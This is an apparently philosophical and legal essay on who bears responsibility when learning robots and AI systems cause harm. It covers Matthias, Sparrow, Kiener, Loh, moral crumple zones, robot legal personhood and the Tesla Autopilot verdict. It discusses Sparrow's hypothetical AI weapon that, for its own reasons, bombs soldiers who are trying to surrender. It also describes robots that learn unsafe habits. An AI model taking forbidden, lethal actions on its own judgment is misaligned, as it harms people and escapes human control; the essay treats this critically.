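The "ought" in the first premise has to mean that the harm requires an answer, as a murder does even before the police have a suspect. It can't mean that a particular person has a duty to answer, because according to the other premises nobody does.

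### Machines that learn on the job

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its name. It begins with machines that don't learn. A manufacturer hands control of such a machine to its buyers by telling them, usually in a manual, what it will do. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down his house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole through no fault of hers, and society bears the cost.

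Now suppose the vehicle learns. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator can point out that she didn't command it to. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle collected the misleading data itself after landing.

Some machines must keep learning to do their job well. Matthias describes the lifts in a ninety-floor tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle lifts should learn to wait there, then unlearn this when the delegates go home. They learn by trial and error, so errors are part of how they work, not a defect. If a lift strands an executive for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, the manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long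 run, but it couldn't have predicted what the lift would do that morning.

A programmer who writes every instruction herself can find and fix her mistakes. If she trains a neural network instead, she can't look up what it has learned, so she has to test it by giving it inputs and checking its outputs. If the network also learns while in use, her test results go out of date. Matthias concludes that designers gradually pass control to the machine and its surroundings.

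Matthias's last example closely resembles the household robot. Sony's robot dog AIBO could learn new movements, and he imagines an advanced version that learns to save battery by galloping. It gallops through the flat and injures a small child. He asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched it on, or nobody.

Matthias shows that nobody could predict the particular collision, but foresight usually concerns kinds of events. A man who lets a large, excitable dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will knock over, and nobody would accept that as an excuse. Matthias half concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the maker of the lifts might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. But whether anybody should have sold a galloping robot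 is surely the main point for the injured child's family.

### A weapon with its own reasons

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a harder case, in which an aircraft directed by an advanced AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft hasn't misidentified them, and it has reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the attack would frighten others. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, and Sparrow asks who could be charged when an AI does it.

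The programmers would be guilty if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case whoever sends it out accepts that risk. And if the weapon learns, it may make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. They already do this with artillery, because an officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this is fair for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks that at some point the officer would be taking the blame for a decision that wasn't hers.

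That leaves the machine. Sparrow argues that to hold someone responsible is to regard him as a fit subject for punishment. We could dock the machine's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered. The suffering would also have to matter morally, so that if the machine later proved innocent, we would feel that we had seriously wronged it. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls this argument against such weapons the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. If a machine could suffer in this way, sending it to war in place of soldiers would defeat the purpose, because we ought to be as concerned about its destruction as about a soldier's death.

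Sparrow compares an intelligent weapon to a child soldier. A child assassin may kill a particular person more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. But he is too young to understand fully what he is doing, so he isn't responsible for it. Nor does his commander control him as she controls a rifle. Sparrow expects intelligent weapons to fall into this middle ground for the foreseeable future, with too much autonomy for us to blame the people who design or use them, but not enough for us to blame the weapons.

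The comparison with child soldiers may hurt Sparrow's argument more than it helps. Most of us would blame a commander who gives a rifle to a ten-year-old, both for recruiting him and for the villagers he shoots. Her inability to control him makes her conduct worse. Sparrow assumes that if an agent acts from its own ends, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. But when a woman hires an assassin, both of them are responsible for the murder.

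Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons. He argues that killing enemies without anyone being responsible treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided on their deaths and why. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. A rule that a human must approve each attack would help for a while, but he expects armies to drop it as combat gets too fast for people and enemies attack the communication links.

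DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a security studies centre of the US Defense Department, describes similar pressure to act faster than people can react. It says the most pressing danger is that commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment. An officer who deliberately gives up control has a poor excuse, much like Hart's captain, who had control until he started drinking.

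The philosopher David Gunkel also places social robots in a middle ground, as neither instruments nor moral subjects. He distinguishes three responses to the gaps in responsibility that new machines open. The first, which he calls "instrumentalism 2.0", renews the view that a robot is a tool, however clever it is, and that people answer for their tools. The second, machine ethics, tries to make the machine itself a moral agent. The third is hybrid responsibility, which people and machines share.

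The tool view leaves responsibility with people but doesn't identify which of them could have prevented the accident. Machine ethics may produce safer robots, though the visitor would still want an answer from somebody who can give it sincerely. Hybrid responsibility fits the facts of most accidents, but if the robot's share is large, the people involved may be held responsible for very little.

### Controlling the risk

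Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the third premise, that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. As Oimann and Tollon (2025) explain his view in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, a commander may have no control over a particular harm and still control the risk of it, so others can fairly hold her responsible. Similarly, a person who lights a firework can't steer it after launch, but does decide whether to light it and who is standing nearby.

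This argument works well against Matthias's examples. Sony could decide whether to sell a robot that experiments with its own gait, and could limit its speed. But a person's control over a risk can be too slight to make them responsible for the harm. Every couple could avoid the risk that their child will become a murderer by staying childless, yet we don't hold parents responsible for a murder their child commits. Responsibility also depends on how likely the harm was, how much the person could have known about it, and whether they had a good reason to take the risk.

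Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, uses earlier control differently, to allocate responsibility when nobody seems to have any. Responsibility should go primarily to people who intentionally and voluntarily did something that led to the loss of control, and who expected to benefit personally from doing it. The manufacturer meets both conditions, since it chose to sell a robot that goes on learning and expected a profit. The couple may meet them too, because they taught the robot to hurry to get their tea sooner.

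Gong's claim that, in theory, every responsibility gap contains at least one such person is doubtful. Volunteers might build a rescue robot, give it away and expect nothing in return. One could count their satisfaction as a personal benefit, but then almost any voluntary act would meet the second condition. The rule is also more convincing about costs than about blame. It seems fair that people who hope to gain from a risk should pay when it goes wrong, but a careful person isn't to blame just because they hoped to gain.

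Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, thinks that the demand to foresee and limit the harm rests on a misunderstanding of autonomy. By definition, nobody can foresee or limit what an autonomous agent does, so even a well-meaning company could not control such a robot after its release. But he means autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, and he says that nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions in this way. The household robot speeds up because months of use have rewarded speed, so on Champagne's view it may not create a responsibility gap.

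Even if a robot had free will, its makers wouldn't be fully excused for what it does. A prisoner has free will, and a parole board can't control what he does after his release. But if the board ignored his threats to kill his wife, its members are partly to blame when he kills her. Champagne himself wants companies either to keep truly autonomous robots off the market or to agree beforehand to accept real consequences for what the robots do. Both proposals assume that people can be held responsible for releasing the robot.

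### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects the second premise, that answering for a harm requires control and foresight, though it looks safer than the third. He uses a case from Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child, despite driving carefully, and could have done nothing to prevent the accident. It would still be callous of the driver to shrug and say it had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks that the parents have a right to an answer from him, and that he should explain what happened, assure them that he took care, and acknowledge his part in it. "I did my best, but I failed" might be most of what he needs to say.

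Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. A person is answerable for a harm if she caused it, or contributed to it, and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. She needn't have been at fault. (Strict liability in law also does without fault, but there, proof of due care makes no difference. On Kiener's view, such proof still protects the driver from blame.)

Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that our reasons still apply after we fail to act on them. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today and doesn't, he has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had a reason to keep pedestrians safe. Now that a child is dead, answering to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do.

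Kiener then applies this to a self-driving car. Carol writes software that speeds the car up when the road ahead looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others are responsible too. Testers, regulators and the designers of the warning display may be answerable as well.

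Not everyone whose work is faulty is answerable for what a robot does. Suppose Dan's settings make the car speed up, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same a moment later. Dan is answerable, but Carol isn't, because her system never affected the car.

So Kiener finds an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. But in practice nobody can demand an answer from everyone involved, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that somebody can help by volunteering to take responsibility. If the head of the company says she does so, the visitor can hold her to it without treating her unfairly.

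The lorry driver example is persuasive, but it may show only that the driver ought to care. A passenger who shrugged would be callous too, and we wouldn't say that the passenger had to answer for the death. Kiener can reply that the parents may demand something of the driver that they can't demand of the passenger. That seems right, but somebody who chose the colour of a warning light two years before the crash is in some ways more like the passenger. Kiener's two conditions would still make her answerable if her choice contributed to the crash and her job included safety.

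Another objection is that being answerable isn't the same as being blameworthy, so there could still be a gap in blame. Kiener asks why we would need blame if everyone involved had given an honest answer. Blame can follow if the answers show that somebody was at fault, but he sees no reason to insist on it beforehand. This is quite convincing for a broken wrist but less so for Sparrow's bombing, where forty engineers could explain themselves honestly and the relatives would still not know of anyone who decided to kill the prisoners.

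*Uncovering the gap* (2025) also argues that the problem isn't new. Depending on how we understand the agency of AI systems, it reduces either to the *problem of many hands*, in which many people contribute to a harm and it is hard to say who is responsible, or to the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group. (How to divide responsibility within such a network, and what liability law already does about it, is a large subject of its own.)

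### Does blame create responsibility?

Philosophers also disagree about what makes someone responsible. Oimann and Tollon think this explains much of the dispute about responsibility gaps. On a *response-independent* theory, a person is responsible because of facts about her, such as what she knew and controlled, and blaming her is appropriate only if those facts hold. On a *response-dependent* theory, which comes from Strawson, the reactive attitudes constitute responsibility.

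Oimann and Tollon classify seven authors by the language they use:

| | There is a gap | There is no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Response-independent | Sparrow, Roff | Himmelreich, Danaher, Kraaijeveld |
| Response-dependent | Nobody found | Tigard, Coeckelbergh |

Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap because he thinks the various ways we hold one another responsible are flexible enough to adjust to new machines. Mark Coeckelbergh stresses that we are responsible *to* others, so we should look at how the machine affects them and what they need from us.

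A response-dependent theory has to explain how a whole society could be wrong about responsibility. Toddlers wouldn't become blameworthy if most people began to blame them for their tantrums. Defenders of the theory usually answer that a reaction must also be *fitting*, meaning that its object gives us the right sort of reason for it. But then the gap can return. If resentment is fitting only towards people who showed ill will or didn't take enough care, and the engineers were careful and kind, the visitor's resentment won't be fitting, however deeply she feels it.

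So the empty box in the table is not a contradiction, and Oimann and Tollon grant that someone could in theory hold that position. A response-dependent theory changes how we describe the gap, but it doesn't remove it unless we also know which reactions are fitting. (Whom people actually blame is a separate question, and some researchers have based surveys on Sparrow's case.)

### Accidents without culprits

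In a 2022 article that Champagne quotes and criticises, Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but denies that they are a problem. The usual worry is that people will stop trying to prevent harm if nobody has to answer for it. Königs replies that a gap can plausibly arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Engineers can still be blamed for carelessness, however autonomous their machine is, so they still have a reason to take care.

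Huzeyfe Demirtas, whose 2023 dissertation Champagne also discusses, compares a military AI to an arrow. If a soldier shoots an arrow into a war zone after taking all reasonable precautions and it kills someone, she isn't responsible for the death. Demirtas thinks the same about a drone that mistakes a civilian for a threat despite the same precautions, and doesn't find this troubling.

Champagne objects that an arrow doesn't choose where to fly. He suggests a better comparison from the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, in which a revolver fires little cartoon cowboys who may decide to go somewhere else, and the hero throws the gun away. This is a good objection to the arrow comparison in Sparrow's case, where the weapon functions as intended and selects its own victims. It is weaker for a drone that misidentifies someone, which is much more like a rifle with a faulty sight.

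Champagne's main objection to Königs is that nobody can consistently admit that there is a responsibility gap and remain indifferent to it. He thinks the term "responsibility gap" works like the word "calamity". A hurricane at sea can exist without being a problem for anyone, but we call something a calamity only if it is bad. Similarly, to say that there is a responsibility gap is to say that responsibility is missing where we need it.

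If Champagne is right about the phrase, Königs can easily reply, as he himself mentions, that there are no responsibility gaps, only harms for which nobody is responsible. He would then be rejecting the first premise, that somebody ought to answer for such harms, and the practical disagreement would not change.

That disagreement is about why a learning robot should be different from the vehicle in the Martian sandstorm, whose loss Matthias accepted was nobody's responsibility. He points to the growing number of machines that nobody controls well enough. A society can accept a rare accident with no culprit more easily than a whole industry that produces them. Champagne adds that people make robots and could choose not to. Both arguments support stricter rules about which robots to sell, but neither shows that somebody must be to blame for each accident that happens after people have followed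 those rules.

### One gap or several?

The visitor may want several things: somebody to blame, an explanation, or a promise that the robot won't hurt anyone else. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps that the single phrase runs together:

- a *culpability gap*, when nobody is a legitimate target of blame, which is the gap that Matthias had in mind;
- a *moral accountability gap*, when people can't explain to each other what they did and why, because they don't understand the system they were using;
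- a *public accountability gap*, when officials can't explain a decision to the citizens it affects;
- an *active responsibility gap*, when the people who design or use a system don't know, or don't care enough about, what they ought to do to prevent harm.

Closing one of these gaps can leave another open. The company might explain the collision in full and show that nobody was culpable. Or it might dismiss a guilty manager without anyone understanding why the robot hurried. The active gap concerns forward-looking responsibility and can exist for years before anybody gets hurt.

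At FAU's *Beyond Responsibility* workshop in April 2026, Giulio Mecacci and Lotte van Elteren added a fifth gap, concerning vulnerability. They argued that sharing control with a machine can distort a person's sense of how much control she has, so that she takes too much or too little responsibility. The worker with the headset might feel guilty about a turn the robot made by itself, or assume the robot would brake when braking was up to her.

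Oimann and Tollon explain that John Danaher used psychological evidence to argue that people have an innate tendency to seek somebody who deserves to suffer for a harm. If robots cause more of the harm and nobody deserves punishment for it, the desire to punish will have no proper target. Danaher calls this the *retribution gap*. The desire could persist even if somebody had answered for the accident in every other way. Steven Kraaijeveld replied that our retributive intuitions are unreliable guides to who deserves blame, and that we can exert some control over them. If he is right, the gap is a reason to manage our feelings rather than to find a culprit. But the desire can still do real damage even if it is unreliable, since the public might pick on a junior engineer.

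Philosophers have also proposed gaps in achievement, meaningfulness, authorship and testimony, and FAU notes that the definitions remain contested. Veluwenkamp (2025) argues in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* that the original concept is defective and should be replaced with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A *control misalignment* occurs when the people who should have control don't. The visitor faces an epistemic gap if she can't find out whether the worker was steering. If the couple's impatience sets the robot's speed but they have no way to see or limit it, that is plausibly a control misalignment.

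These concepts are more useful to an engineer or an investigator than "responsibility gap", because each suggests something to do, such as keeping records of who was steering or giving the couple a speed dial. But they seem to leave out the case that worried Matthias, in which nobody is to blame. Then there is nobody to identify, and the right people may already have had control.

### The household robot, twice

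Suppose first that the company knew from its tests that the robots speed up in quiet hallways. An engineer had proposed a speed limit at blind corners, but the managers rejected it because reviewers like fast robots. The third premise is then false. The managers didn't know which visitor would get hurt, but they knew how it would happen and could have prevented it. Königs would blame them for negligence, and Matthias's footnote about dangerous lifts applies to them if they gave no warning. If they did warn the couple, and the couple kept telling the robot to hurry, the couple share the blame. There is no gap in culpability, although the visitor may struggle to get the test results.

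In another version of the story, the company has limited the robot's speed, tested it in thousands of homes and given clear warnings. The couple hang a large mirror at the end of the hallway. At first the robot stops whenever it sees a person in the mirror, but nobody is ever there, and over several months it learns to ignore human figures at that spot. One evening, while the mirror is away for repair, the visitor stands where it used to hang, and the robot runs into her. The company had tested robots with mirrors and never seen anything like this, and we'll assume that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

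Himmelreich's reply succeeds only in part. The company controlled the risk that its robots would learn something dangerous, since it could have sold robots that don't learn after leaving the factory. But if the robots are useful and hurt very few people, it may have been reasonable to take this risk. So his reply identifies the people who decided to sell the robot, but it doesn't show that they did wrong. Gong's rule still works as a way to decide who should pay the hospital bill, because the company expected to profit from a robot that adapts, but it would be harsh to use the rule to call the engineers guilty.

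Kiener's reply holds up best. The company and its engineers contributed to the collision and had an obligation to guard against collisions, so they owe the visitor an explanation even though they did nothing wrong. The couple owe her one too, though theirs can be short. Königs's view also holds up and is compatible with Kiener's, since several people can owe an explanation when nobody is to blame. Tigard could add that asking for explanations is one of our ordinary ways of holding people responsible. This leaves mainly Danaher's gap, the visitor's wish that somebody should suffer for her wrist, and it isn't clear that anyone ought to satisfy that wish.

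Sparrow's weapon is harder to accept on these terms. If it bombs the prisoners for a reason nobody could have foreseen, its makers can explain how that happened, but an explanation seems far too little to offer the relatives. The better conclusion is Sparrow's own, that armies shouldn't use such a weapon. Knowing that it might decide to kill prisoners is enough reason not to use it, whether or not anyone would be to blame.

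The company also can't keep claiming that nobody could have foreseen the accident. Once it has read the report on the mirror, it knows that its robots can learn to ignore people. If it changes nothing and another visitor gets hurt in front of another missing mirror, the company is in the same position as in the first version of the story.

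## How is responsibility divided among the people behind a robot?

If the company's managers rejected a speed limit at blind corners, they are to blame for the visitor's broken wrist, but others may share the blame. The supplier of the language model may have known that its software is bad at spotting people in doorways. The remote worker may have seen the robot hurry and told nobody. The couple kept asking the robot to be quick. Philosophers who study such cases mostly separate the tasks that each person had, while courts must also decide how much money each party owes.

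### Responsibility networks

In *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, Loh takes the idea of a *responsibility network* from the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser and develops it. Loh's examples are the climate, the global financial markets and road traffic. Such a network has six characteristics:

1. It is enormous.
2. It is very hard to identify the responsible subjects, or the authority, or the criteria.
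3. It is unclear whether anybody can pin down concrete responsibilities at all.
4. It combines several different responsibilities.
5. The parties hold different positions, so that one party may be the subject of one responsibility, the object of another and the authority for yet another.
6. The five places often overlap, as when children are both what their parents are responsible for and the ones to whom they owe it.

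Road traffic involves drivers, car owners, manufacturers, programmers, driving instructors, lawyers, pedestrians and the general public. Nobody could be responsible for all of it, so Loh divides it into smaller objects of responsibility, such as getting people safely from A to B, designing pleasant streets and preparing children for traffic. Each of these tasks has its own subject, authority, addressee and standards.

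One couple's hallway isn't enormous, but it belongs to a network of household robots that may become so. The same method works there:

| Subject | Object | Authority | Addressee | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | Selling a robot with no speed limit at corners | A court | The visitor | Product liability law |
| The model supplier | Telling the maker what the model tends to miss | The maker, or a court if they fall out | The maker, and people in its customers' homes | The supply contract and safety law |
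| The remote worker | Watching the hallway while she steers | Her employer | The couple and their guests | Work rules and ordinary care |
| The couple | Warning guests and not encouraging haste | Their consciences, and the visitor | The visitor | What hosts owe their guests |

The visitor is an addressee throughout, and she is also an authority when she asks the couple to explain themselves. The worker has to answer to her employer, who is responsible for giving her a headset that doesn't freeze.

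A table like this one shows who had which task, but not how responsible each party is if several fail. Under Loh's rule, the parties are responsible to the extent that they have the necessary abilities. All the adults in the hallway case have them, including the visitor. The rule can excuse a toddler, but it can't divide responsibility between an engineer and a customer who are equally reasonable. To do that, we need to know what each of them knew and could have changed.

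### Which places can the robot fill?

The robot is most easily seen as something others are responsible for. The couple must charge it and install its updates, and the maker must repair it, much as parents must look after a child.

The robot can't be the authority that holds people responsible, because it can't demand and weigh an answer from them. Its records may still be evidence of who was steering when the visitor fell.

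Loh also denies that a self-driving car can be the subject, because several humans are better qualified. This is an odd reason, since an apprentice electrician is less qualified than her boss but can still be responsible for a badly wired socket. Loh's better reason is that today's machines lack the abilities a subject needs or have them only weakly. Loh imagines future machines that are more like almost grown-up children. Such machines might partly excuse their human "parents" after an accident, but never completely.

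An addressee needs no abilities, so Loh allows that a robot might be one. When the visitor's brother kicks the robot down the stairs, he has to answer for it, but so far only because of what he owes the couple. The robot would be an addressee only if he also owed something to the robot itself. If instrumental value alone made something an addressee, a vase would be one too.

### The nearest human

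When many parties share responsibility for a robot, each can blame another, and they often blame whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, according to the ethnographers' organisation EPIC, a person in a highly automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, which protects the technology at the expense of its nearest operator.

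The blog Memex, which carries a newspaper column on Elish's idea, mentions the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver of an Uber test car. The Uber car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 when it killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving tests. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

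She was at fault, but the case is still a plausible example of disproportionate blame, because the people who had switched off the brakes faced no charges. People in her position stop paying attention because the machine nearly always works. The Harvard Journal of Law & Technology discusses the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots, used to a reliable system, didn't check the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they knew too little about what the plane was doing to save it. A legal duty to stay alert can't ensure that an operator is alert when such a machine fails.

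The worker with the headset is in a similar position. Suppose the robot is programmed to hand over control whenever its software is unsure, and it does so one second before it reaches the visitor. The company's records will then show that a human was steering. If the company handles every awkward moment this way, its workers will appear to be at fault for most of its accidents. Anyone investigating the fall should therefore ask whether the worker had control, how long she had it, and what she could see.

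### Making the robot a legal person

Making the robot itself the defendant might seem simpler than dividing responsibility among people. In law, anything that can hold rights and duties, including a company, is a *legal person*. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for robots in the long run. At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they caused.

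Loriga (2026), in *The ethics of regulation*, describes this as an attempt to shift responsibility onto the systems themselves, and rejects it. That is fair as a description of one clause. But the resolution also stated that for the time being a human must be responsible, and that the longer someone had trained a robot, the greater that person's responsibility should be. (The couple, after months of urging theirs to hurry, might not have welcomed this.)

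More than 150 experts objected to the idea of electronic persons in an open letter in 2018. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

One practical difficulty is that a robot has no money. If the maker or an insurer has to provide it, the visitor could just as well claim from them directly. If the maker could put 5,000 euros into the robot's account and owe nothing more, the visitor would have to pay the rest of her costs.

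In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders for two thousand years. Her examples include Roman corporate bodies, modern companies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. Legal authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace these officeholders. An AI agent reverses the arrangement, because it can act for itself but has no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is in charge. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with such agents. That seems right, since a river with legal personality doesn't need to understand anything as long as someone acts on its behalf.

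Some American states have enacted laws that rule out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law also rules it out for plants, weather and astronomical objects. Ohio's House Bill 469, a proposal, goes further. As introduced in 2025, it would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies, and make their owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause.

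If the law denies a robot personhood, it still has to settle who pays for an injury the robot causes. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a white paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay that separates *status*, which is whether something is a legal person, from *attribution*, which is who the law treats as intending its conduct and being responsible for it. Courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds, and hold employers responsible for what their employees do. They could attribute a robot's conduct to its maker or user in the same way. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts consider how far the system went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design invited people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where it was used.

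### "The machine did it"

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. According to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, these defendants can no longer argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada had tried a similar defense in Canada after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost.

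The bar is narrow. A plaintiff must still prove that the system caused the harm, and defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen it or that somebody else was more at fault. In the version of the hallway accident with the missing mirror, the company could still defend itself, but not merely by saying that the robot acted by itself.

As it stands, this law would not let makers use Loh's idea of an almost grown-up robot as a partial excuse. That seems sensible while no robot is a responsible agent. But the law also covers people who merely used a system, including the couple. They know far less about the robot than the company does, yet they can't plead that it acted on its own either. If courts don't look carefully at what each defendant could have foreseen, a law meant to stop companies from blaming their machines might make the couple another crumple zone.

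### The robot as a defective product

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims of this kind easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against a careless owner or remote operator therefore still depend mainly on the law of each country.

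The European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. Under the directive, the visitor has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

Several of its rules apply to the household robot. Software counts as a product, so the model supplier may be liable alongside the maker if the model is defective. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A maker that controls a robot through updates can't escape liability just by showing that the defect appeared after the sale. If the technology is so complex that the visitor would have excessive difficulty proving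 that the robot was defective or that the defect caused her injury, the court can presume either one once she has shown that it is likely.

A maker can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country has chosen to exclude this defence. This is harder than showing that its own engineers were careful, because the test is what anyone could have known.

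The directive also favours victims when harm has more than one cause. If a defect and the couple's carelessness together caused the fall, the visitor can still collect full compensation from the maker, which may then try to recover some of it from others. But her own carelessness can reduce her claim.

### The Tesla verdict

In August 2025, an American jury more visibly divided responsibility for a crash that happened in Florida on 25 April 2019. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

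The Miami jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. Tesla's share of the compensation came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Dividing these figures by 0.33 gives the approximate value of the whole harm:

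| In millions of dollars | Benavides's estate | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the whole harm | 59 | 70 | 129 |
| McGee's share (67%) | 39.5 | 46.9 | 86.4 |
| Tesla's share (33%) | 19.5 | 23.1 | 42.6 |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | 200 |
| Tesla's bill | | | 242.6 |

The jury blamed the driver, McGee, twice as much as Tesla and assigned the company a third of the compensation. But more than four fifths of Tesla's bill was $200 million in punitive damages. The jury had decided that the way Tesla designed and released Autopilot helped to make drivers inattentive. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. Under a rule like the European one, which lets a victim collect the full compensation from the maker, Tesla might also have had to pay McGee's $86.4 million share and then try to recover it from him.

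Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Electrek, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The amount this limit allows depends on which compensation is multiplied. Three times Tesla's own share is about $128 million, which would cut its total bill to roughly $170 million. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above the $200 million in punitive damages that the jury awarded.

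Curley (2026) reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* that the victims' side replied that McGee, the driver, had been misled about how safe Autopilot was. On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, according to Curley (2026) in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car.

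Both explanations can be true and, judging by its percentages, the jury thought both were. McGee was reckless, and a company that encourages drivers to trust a system too much can expect some of them to be reckless in this way. The verdict goes against the pattern that Elish described, although it is only one case and may be overturned. Many similar cases had ended before trial because judges dismissed them or Tesla settled (Fortune, 2025).

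### Hilbert's five layers

The Miami jury divided fault between two parties. A robot that runs on somebody else's language model has more, and Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, offers a method for tracing them. The article appeared in the journal PNAS. Hilbert starts from the objective, such as a reward function, that every learning machine needs, and points out that a human being has to choose it. People then make further choices at every later stage. Hilbert distinguishes five layers of choice, which in the hallway case might look like this:

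| Layer | Who chooses | In the hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors and developers | They reward the robot for quick deliveries |
| 1. Training | Developers | They train it mostly in empty corridors |
| 2. Deployment | The company that offers it to customers | It sells the robot without a speed limit or a warning about guests |
| 3. Use | The couple | They tell it to hurry |
| 4. Care afterwards | Users and operators | They see a near miss and do nothing |

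At each layer, Hilbert asks whether we can attribute the choice to the party as something it did intentionally, whether the choice caused the harm and harm of that kind was foreseeable, and what share of the responsibility the party then has. The more specific a party's intention was, the more it has to answer for. For example, someone who makes a die that always lands on six has chosen that result, and so has more to answer for than someone who makes a fair die and chooses only the odds.

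The odds of an accident can greatly affect how responsibility should be divided. Suppose that each time a robot took a corner, it had a 1 in 7,776 chance of knocking someone over, the same as the chance of rolling five sixes in a row with a fair die. The couple might never see an accident, but a company with 10,000 robots that each took twenty corners a day would hear of about 26 falls daily. The company would know much more about the risk than the couple, which is a good reason to give it the larger share of responsibility.

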